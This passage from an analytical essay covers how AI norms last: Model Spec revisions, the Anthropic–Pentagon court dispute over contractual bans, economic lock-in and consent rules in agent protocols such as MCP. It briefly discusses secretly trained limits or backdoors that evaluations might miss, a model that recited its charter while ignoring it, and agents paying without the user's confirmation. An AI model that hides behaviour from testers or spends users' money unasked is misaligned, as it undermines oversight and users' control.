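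### Were the changes corrections?

Norms in released models change faster than public pledges usually do. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 889 days, and Google's ban on weapons work lasted more than six years. OpenAI reversed its position on white lies in 58 days, the GPT-4o update took two days to reach everyone, and a single edit changed Grok within hours. But OpenAI and xAI also repaired the faults in GPT-4o and Grok within days or hours, while Anthropic has not restored its unilateral promise to pause.

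A developer that revises its rules often may be correcting mistakes, and many of OpenAI's published revisions seem to do that. The ban on white lies made the honesty rule stricter. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section, which users can't override, to discourage users from becoming isolated or emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced further rules in December for users aged 13 to 17, including rules on self-harm and sexual or violent role-play. In September 2025, OpenAI had placed its most basic rules above its own system messages, which previously had the same authority. That change limits what OpenAI can tell a model to do at runtime, though the company can still rewrite the rules.

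Most of the known failures, by contrast, were accidents or, if xAI's account is right, the work of someone who evaded the company's controls. This is almost the reverse of what happened with pledges, which companies weakened on purpose and usually explained. The difference may partly reflect what outsiders can see. A company has good reason to announce new protections for teenagers. If it deliberately made a model a little less frank about a business partner's products, it might leave this out of the release notes, and a test with three prompts on the subject would probably miss the change.

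People also disagree about what counts as a repair. A Chinese regulator would see R1 1776 as missing a safeguard, while someone who wants to read about Tiananmen Square would call it a correction and consider the rounded version faulty.

OpenAI's rules on asking for confirmation are harder to classify. In April 2025, the Model Spec directed the model to weigh the downsides of asking a question against those of making a wrong assumption, and gave a financial transaction as an example of something hard to reverse. By October, OpenAI had added that the model should ask first if an action goes beyond what the user's request clearly implies. If the action is logically necessary to carry out the request, the model should say what it is going to do but doesn't need to wait for approval.

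Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the 9:15 train ticket to Boston. This requires paying, so on a plain reading of this section the agent can announce the purchase and go ahead without asking, unless another rule or the payment system stops it. Many travellers would welcome that, but if the agent has picked the wrong Boston, the user will find out after it has paid.

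## What did the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute show about contracts and trained limits?

In early 2026, Anthropic still refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, although it and its main competitors had been loosening their broader bans on military work. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. One ruled for Anthropic in August, and the other for the department in September.

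Both courts had to consider whether Anthropic could change Claude after the military received it. The case therefore produced unusually detailed evidence about which of the company's limits were built into the software and which existed only in writing.

### What the military received

Judge Rita Lin described Claude's protections in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which she issued on 27 August. The commercial version has three layers:

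- Alignment training makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably.
- Runtime safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene.
- A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with Claude.

Since March 2025 the military had been using a separate product, Claude Gov, which kept only some of these protections. Its runtime safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow* reports that Anthropic was retraining Claude Gov to accept tasks that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information.

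Anthropic had relaxed the usage policy too. By January 2026 it let the military use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some kinds of intelligence gathering. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Those two bans existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. If an official had asked Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages for signs of disloyalty, Claude's general training might have led it to refuse, but Anthropic couldn't count on that. If the model had complied, the company would probably have learned of the breach only from a leak.

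The layers that could stop a government user did stop one in 2025, though neither side had a bad purpose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency's staff could see that the prompts had failed, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A contractual ban would not have interrupted the agency's work this way, but it also would not have stopped a user determined to break it.

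### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to AI. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons in his emails to the department. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This directly challenges the department's wording, because a promise to stay within the law offers no protection where the law has a gap.

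On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

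Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Claude was unsuitable.

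### Could Anthropic reach a model it had already delivered?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

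Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this to a model in use. The government did not rebut evidence that a deployed Claude model doesn't degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or patch it like ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

Cloud providers and the department run their own security tests and evaluations before the new model goes into service. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

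After delivery, Anthropic could therefore neither strengthen nor remove whatever norms Claude Gov had acquired in training, at least in the copy the military was using. Robert Moses's engineers were in a somewhat similar position once the concrete had set.

The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings people can't fully inspect, and relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had really punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to an agreement. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process and misused the supply chain statute.

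Although deployed models had been found to be static, the government said in a later court filing that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. In effect, the department feared that Anthropic would move its limits from the contract into the weights.

The department's own tests partly address this. Testers would quickly notice if a new version of Claude refused to discuss drones. They could more easily miss one that did slightly worse work on a few kinds of surveillance task. An interviewer would similarly have missed the change in the ship-dispatching model that recited its charter while ignoring it. But the department did not discuss in its record what its tests could detect, so Lin had little reason to assume they would fail.

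The worry about secret changes also undermined the government's account of the dispute. Lin observed that if the department feared such changes whatever its contract said, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the department's terms. A company that gives up a written limit can still change its model through training.

### "Trapped in amber"

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court, and each designation had to be challenged separately. Lin's ruling dealt with only one. The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

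| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
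| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority of the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

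The two courts hardly disagreed about the engineering. Lin focused on the copy the military already had, while the majority focused on the versions that would replace it. In a slower industry, the military might have kept the old version for a decade. But at the hearing in May, the judges heard that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

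That hearing also exposed a weakness in the government's case. Katsas was willing to set aside the talk of a kill switch but was still concerned that Claude was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would apply equally to a competitor's model, so only Anthropic's refusal and the distrust that followed set it apart from other suppliers.

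The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer's ability to train a safeguard into its next model can count as part of a security risk, even if the developer is entirely open about its aims. The department had listed Anthropic's ability to change "system guardrails and model weights" among its reasons. Lessig expected governments to control code by pressuring the few companies that own it, and this interpretation gives an American government a strong way to do so.

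Henderson read the statute more narrowly. It lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She didn't think Congress meant to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforced limits the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

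Her distinction between open and deceptive limits seems right for this kind of norm. The department could read Anthropic's two bans before it used Claude, but it would have had to discover a secretly trained limit. If the law treats both kinds of limit as manipulation, a developer has less reason to state its limits openly.

The department had a legitimate interest in knowing whether its software would work. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued after Lin's ruling that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital AI system (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The best evidence for this was Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack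 would hardly have time to wait for the company's answer.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the record linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

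The ruling may not last. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Lin set aside the other designation, but the one under the 2018 statute remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

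### What Anthropic paid to keep two clauses

Anthropic could have removed the bans in minutes, without any retraining, because they were sentences in a contract. Keeping them put at risk an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million and, after Hegseth's threats, a great deal of other business.

Anthropic estimated in evidence to the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

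The billions were a forecast, and Anthropic had reason to stress the damage because it was asking a judge for help. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Amodei said in early March that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of customers, because the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Even so, when Anthropic refused on 26 February, it didn't know how far the government would go or whether a court would intervene.

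Anthropic stood to gain a great deal by giving way, so under the earlier model of reversal costs, it must have had very strong reasons not to abandon the bans. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have feared losing staff, or looking weak to customers who had followed the dispute in the newspapers.

This firmness is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic published it on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Within three days, the company had given up one written norm and risked billions of dollars to keep two others. All three were declared in words, so that can't explain why two of them lasted.

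One possible explanation is that Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused, while the bans ruled out only two uses by one kind of customer. Another is that the public understands a ban on killer robots more easily than a threshold in a safety policy. Anthropic may also have cared more about the bans. One dispute isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, or whether a company with less money would have done the same.

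We also can't tell from the dispute whether the bans changed what the military did. Anthropic kept the bans in its contract, but it couldn't see how the department was using Claude while the contract was in force. Anthropic had never tried to train these two limits into Claude Gov's weights, so the dispute didn't test how well they would have withstood the same pressure if they had been trained in.

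### The customer who leaves

Hegseth told Amodei when they met that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever have a veto over it. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. That deal also included limits, but their wording was open to interpretation. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". His judgment should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

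The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A contract binds a customer only while the customer wants the product, and a trained limit has the same weakness. If Anthropic had managed to train Claude Gov never to help with mass surveillance, the department could have given that work to another company's model, and the limit would have stayed in Claude's weights without affecting the surveillance.

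Dropping Claude took time and work. Trump gave the department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying it in the meantime. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to work out where they had used Claude and, in some cases, re-engineer what they sold to the government. A supplier whose product is hard to replace can insist on its terms for longer.

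Anthropic's technical lead may have helped it in the same way. In April, the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials soon discussed with Amodei how they might work together on it. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports in the court record. The government was still arguing in court that the company was too risky to use. But such a lead gives a supplier influence only until a competitor catches up.

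Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Her ruling lifted a punishment but gave Anthropic no right to sell Claude to the military. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees with her, Anthropic will have defended its right to write the two bans into its contracts, but the department will still be able to buy from a company that leaves them out. The bans would bind the military whichever model it chose only if every capable supplier insisted on them or Congress made them law.

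## Do norms written into protocols for AI agents last?

The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's two bans by buying its AI from another company. A norm in a shared protocol is harder to escape, because a company that abandons the protocol can no longer deal with the others who use it. If most online shops refused orders without a record of the user's confirmation, an agent's developer would have to supply the record or do without those shops.

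Economists call it lock-in when people stick with an earlier choice because switching is too hard, even if a better option exists. Lock-in keeps people using a protocol, but whether its norms last also depends on who can edit it.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. At first the drivers choose at random. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the rest join it, and paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing. His real examples include early clocks. Some, such as the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, but that convention died out after about 1550.

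His model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of adopter, who arrive one at a time in random order. R adopters naturally prefer A and S adopters prefer B, but both also gain from joining a technology that many others use. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the payoffs as follows, where nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology:

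| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

The first term is the technology's value to that adopter if nobody else used it, and r and s are the value that each earlier adopter adds. An S adopter gives up her favourite and picks A when aS + s × nA is greater than bS + s × nB. Rearranged, the condition is:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) ÷ s

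Once A's lead passes that gap, every newcomer picks A and the lead can only grow. B has a matching threshold.

Suppose that A and B are payment protocols for AI agents, and that only A requires the user to confirm each purchase. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that cautious developers value A at 100 and B at 75, hurried developers value A at 75 and B at 100, and each earlier adopter of a protocol adds 2 to its value. A hurried developer will choose A once it leads by more than 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 adopters, so once either protocol leads by 13, every later developer will choose it. If each new developer is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, each protocol has an even chance of winning, and on average 169 developers will choose before one gains that lead.

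A campaign that persuaded the first five developers to choose A would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 69%. Reversing the result later is much more expensive. When A is 13 ahead, a payment of just over 1 unit would bring the next hurried developer back to B, but when A is 100 ahead, it would take more than 175 units. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology the market has excluded, but a large enough one can drive out the winner. The published version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

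To keep the mathematics simple, Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology, that adopters can't wait, and that each adopter's version stays fixed after she chooses it. The last assumption fits protocols badly. Even if a thousand developers were unable to leave protocol A, its maintainers could still delete the confirmation rule from the next version. Lock-in would then work against the norm, because the developers and users who wanted it couldn't switch to another protocol.

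### How often do markets get stuck with something worse?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects, but doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology when people know about a better one. If two options are equally good, it does no harm if one wins by chance. If the losing option's advantages emerged only later, people may regret the choice, but nobody could have made a better one at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only when people knew of a feasible improvement and still didn't get it.

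Liebowitz and Margolis test this on a second example of Arthur's, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B. Arthur's adopters all choose A, although on one reading of his figures B would be better for everyone once more than 30 people used it. They reply that adopters who knew the figures and expected a large market would choose B from the start. B's owner could also pay early adopters to join and recover the money later. With 100 adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

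Their real-world example is the contest between the video recorder formats Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS was outselling it within months of going on sale there in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger but recorded for longer, and buyers cared more about recording time than compactness. A later survey by Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked into inferior options, though it noted that less was known about other settings.

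A clearly better product can therefore overturn an early lead, but it is less certain that a better norm can. The owner in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument invests because it expects to profit. Most agent protocols are free to use, so a sponsor has fewer ways to recover its money. Also, developers and shops choose the protocol, while the users whose money is at stake gain most from a confirmation rule, so a protocol without the rule could suit everyone who had a say in adopting it.

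### Two privacy signals

Web browsers have carried two almost identical privacy signals, with very different results. Do Not Track, which researchers proposed in 2009, was a line the browser added to each request for a web page to indicate that the user did not want companies to track her across the web. Firefox added it in 2011, and the other major browsers followed. Websites could read the signal, but the technology did not make them act on it.

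A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, spent years trying to settle how websites should respond to the Do Not Track signal, but advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups could not agree. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertisers argued that it no longer reflected a user's choice. California passed a law in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded, and most websites ignored the signal. The working group closed in January 2019, Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, and Firefox dropped it in 2025.

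Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is also a single line in the browser's request. It tells a website not to sell or share the user's personal data, and California's privacy regulations require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to treat it as a valid legal request. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case that the state's attorney general had brought partly because the company ignored the signal. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027.

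Global Privacy Control and Do Not Track are engineered in nearly the same way, so the law is the most likely reason that Global Privacy Control has fared better. The request it sends is also narrower, which makes it easier for regulators to define and investigate than tracking in general. Whether it lasts now depends on California's legislature and on officials who are willing to bring cases. In states and countries without such a law, websites can ignore it much as they ignored Do Not Track.

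### Thirty years of robots.txt

Robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, has depended on goodwill since the Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, standardised it only in 2022, and stated that the rules are not a form of access control. For most of that time the arrangement suited both sides, because search engines needed websites to index and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

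AI crawlers changed the bargain because they collect pages to train models or answer questions and may send few readers back. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but academic research also found noncompliance. Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University studied 130 self-identified bots for 40 days while varying the instructions in the file. The bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

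The format itself has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps because it requires so little. Crawlers obeyed it as long as doing so benefited their operators. A website owner who wants more than voluntary compliance now has to recognise crawlers and block them at the server.

### Encryption and human rights

Engineers have had more success with encryption. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack", which committed its engineers to design protocols that resist such monitoring where possible. By Google's measurements, Chrome users loaded 30% to 45% of pages over encrypted connections in 2015, depending on the type of device, and 95% to 99% by about 2020.

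RFC 7258 was a declaration and did not itself encrypt anything. HTTP/2, the IETF's next version of the web's main protocol, didn't require encryption because the IETF's members couldn't agree to make it compulsory. But the major browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so websites that wanted the faster protocol had to encrypt. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project, began giving away the certificates that websites need for encryption, which had often cost money. In 2018, Chrome started labeling unencrypted sites "not secure".

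The norm spread because a few browser makers shared it and could penalize websites that did not follow it. Websites also benefited, since encryption protects their customers from thieves. These incentives make it hard to tell how much the declaration contributed, although it gave engineers who wanted encryption an agreed reason to insist on it.

Niels ten Oever, a scholar of internet governance, found that other human rights were much harder to write into internet standards. He helped lead a research group on human rights within the IETF's sister organisation, and co-wrote a set of questions that engineers could ask about how a new protocol would affect free expression, privacy and similar concerns. The document was published in 2017 as research, not as a standard, so engineers can ignore it. In his 2020 dissertation, ten Oever concluded that the engineering community's overriding norm was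 to connect networks, and that the community tended to resist or reshape social norms that did not serve this purpose. It helped encryption that engineers could treat surveillance as a technical attack, but an agent that spends a user's money without asking her is harder to describe as a flaw in the network.

### Consent in the Model Context Protocol

The best-known agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It lets an AI application use outside tools and data, such as a company's database or a booking service. The application contains a client that sends requests, and the tool's provider runs a server that answers them.

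The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification marks the force of each rule with capital letters: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. Its first version (2024) said that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" was in lower case, so it had no formal force under the document's convention. The same page also said that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

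Twenty months later, the wording on consent had barely changed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-use section of the July 2026 specification, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It also leaves developers free to design the user interface as they like. The consent norm has survived every revision of MCP, but only as a recommendation, so a company could build an agent that buys plane tickets without asking anyone and still comply with every mandatory rule.

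The requirements mostly concern messages that a program can check. According to the list of changes to the Model Context Protocol (2026), if a login server names itself in its reply, the client must verify that it is the server the client expected. This prevents an attacker from substituting one login server for another. The list only recommends that a client identify itself with each request, and the client can send any name. The protocol has no standard field for a spending limit.

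One rule about users did become stricter. Earlier versions of the protocol recommended that a server ask the user questions only while handling a request from her or her agent. The release candidate for the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made this compulsory, so a server can't interrupt her with a question about something neither she nor her agent started. A program can check compliance with this rule too, because the new format gives the server no way to send a question on its own.

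The July version also changed how a tool asks for confirmation. Suppose an agent tells a file server to delete three files:

1. The server replies that it needs more input, and attaches a question such as "Delete 3 files?"
2. The client puts the question to the user and collects her answer.
3. The client sends the original request again with the answer attached, and the server acts on it.

Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to tell users what a new project will cost before creating it. The method makes confirmation easier to build, and a server can be designed to require an answer before it acts. But the server receives only what the client sends, so it can't distinguish a client that automatically answers "yes" from one whose user always agrees.

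The later draft overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) omits another consent principle because the maintainers are phasing out the feature it covered. That feature, called "sampling", lets a server ask the client's AI model to generate text, and the 2024 overview required users to approve every such request. Existing applications can keep using sampling for at least a year.

### Who can rewrite MCP?

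According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the July release was the fifth version of the specification, which works out to about one every five months. It was also the largest revision since the launch. It removed the opening exchange in which client and server identified themselves, and the sessions that linked later messages, which broke software written for the old design.

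The maintainers redesigned the protocol when it already had a very large installed base. According to the announcement of the final version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but many companies clearly had to adapt. They stayed with MCP, as Arthur's model would predict, but their dependence on it did not stop a handful of people from redesigning it.

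The governance page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers. Anyone can propose a change in public, and the core maintainers vote on it. A lead maintainer can veto any decision, and the lead maintainers appoint and remove the others. Maintainers have no term limits. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board took charge of budgets and membership, but the maintainers kept control of the technology (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

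The maintainers could drop the recommendation on human approval in the next version, but they would have to do it in public, which greatly extends a norm's life in the earlier model of reversal costs. The July version also introduced a minimum of twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. That would give opponents time to organise, or even to copy the openly licensed specification and maintain their own version. However, the rule covers technical features, and it is doubtful whether a sentence of advice counts as one.

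An application's developer can abandon the norm more quietly, by switching off confirmation prompts in an update without telling anyone, and the application will still comply fully with MCP. The security company Akamai argues that the July version makes developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries, though it also says the update ends some old risks, including unsolicited prompts.

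The new version does give employers a way to impose their own norms. Every request over the web must now carry the name of the tool in its header, where an employer's network equipment can read it without opening the rest of the message. Servers must reject any request whose header and contents don't match. An employer could therefore block all calls from its network to a payment tool.

### Payments, identities and preferences

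Other agent protocols divide the same norms differently. Several are changing quickly, so each entry in the table gives the version or date it describes.

| Protocol | Consent | Identity | Spending limit | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 | Recommended | Client's name recommended | Absent | Individual maintainers |
| Agent2Agent 0.3, July 2025 | Left to each agent | Credentials checked, signed profile optional | Absent | Committee of company representatives |
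| Agent Payments Protocol, September 2025 | Required, but can be given in advance | Signed approvals | Possible in the user's instructions | Google, with partners |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, September 2025 | Left to the application | Credentials required | Required for each payment token | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Web Bot Auth, 2025 drafts | Absent | Signature on each request | Absent | IETF working group |
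| AI preferences, 2025 drafts | States publishers' wishes | Absent | Absent | IETF working group |

Agent2Agent, which Google launched in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies delegate work to one another. It reached version 0.3 in under four months. An agent can pause a task to ask for input or permission, but the protocol lets the agent's developer decide when. If an AI travel agent hands a booking to an airline's agent, the protocol doesn't require either to check that the traveller agreed.

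Payment protocols are stricter, presumably because banks and shops lose money when a customer disputes a charge. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user approves a specific basket with a cryptographic signature, which a shop or bank can verify later. One field, set to "yes" by default, records whether she must confirm the final basket. She can change it to "no" only if she has signed instructions in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale. The protocol therefore always requires consent, but the user can give it before the agent has found anything to buy.

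OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took another approach in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The payment company issues a token that works for one shop, up to a stated maximum and until a stated time, instead of giving an agent's platform free use of a card. The maximum is a required field. If the payment company enforces it, a token capped at $200 can't pay for a $900 flight, even if the model has lost all its trained caution. However, the software that requests the token also chooses the cap, so the cap protects the user only if it reflects what she agreed to.

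Web Bot Auth lets a website verify who sent a request. An agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of websites from unwanted traffic, has promoted the method, and the IETF set up a working group on it in 2025. Agents can still send unsigned requests, and each website decides whether to answer them. A website could use signatures to enforce the rules in its robots.txt file against companies that identify themselves. A crawler that didn't sign its requests, or that imitated an ordinary browser, would remain hard to catch.

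Another IETF group has been working since January 2025 on a common vocabulary that publishers can use to state, for instance, that AI companies may index a page but not train on it. The group missed its original deadline of August 2025, and its charter excludes technical enforcement. The result will be more precise than robots.txt but, like robots.txt, will depend on goodwill unless a law makes it binding, as California did for Global Privacy Control.

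### Private standards and the firms that write them

The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, want private standards to play a large part in governing AI. They compare such standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and don't claim that the standards are ideal. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unachievable ideal.

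They argue that developers can try competing standards and adopt the best, whereas a mistaken legal requirement binds everyone. They add that people who know the technology write the standards and can revise them quickly, and that the standards apply across borders. One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, an American government standard of the 1990s that would have given the police access to encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, researchers found serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. By contrast, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range.

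MCP fits this account in several ways. Its maintainers responded to developers' complaints with a major redesign within months, faster than most legislatures could have. But most of those complaints were about reliability and scale. Developers notice at once when a protocol slows their servers, and they tell the maintainers, whereas a user whose agent never asks for her consent may not know that MCP exists or that she could complain to its maintainers.

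Mueller and Yoo concede that standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but they believe good institutional design and government support can keep both problems manageable. The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tried institutional design. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, a rule meant to prevent capture by any single organisation, according to the original governance proposal. Yet when the Agentic AI Foundation held a public discussion with four leading maintainers in April 2026, they worked for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (*MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026). The rule may well stop one company from taking over, but it does less about interests that all four share, such as making agents easy to deploy.

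Large firms dominate not only through bad intent but also because they can pay for the great deal of skilled time it takes to maintain a standard. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists, but a consumer group with three staff can't follow every list. Ten Oever's work suggests that even people who take part have trouble if their concerns don't match what the engineers already regard as their job.

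Mueller and Yoo see competition between standards bodies as a discipline on complacent organisations, because participants are free to leave. They give the example of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who grew tired of the IETF's slow debates in the 1990s and formed the World Wide Web Consortium with other browser developers. But a company that dislikes a strict consent rule could also leave and take its work to a body with a looser one.

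The experience with privacy signals is better evidence for their second remedy, government support, than for private standards alone. Engineers designed Global Privacy Control outside government, and a regulator then gave it legal force. The Do Not Track working group had experts, open discussion and representatives of every side, but its members couldn't agree on a rule that would cost some of them money.

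### Is it better to set the norms early?

Arthur's model provides the usual argument for acting early. In the example above, winning over five developers at the start made a large difference, and reversing a lead of 100 was extremely expensive. On this view, people who want agents to ask for consent should get that rule into the protocols before millions of agents depend on them.

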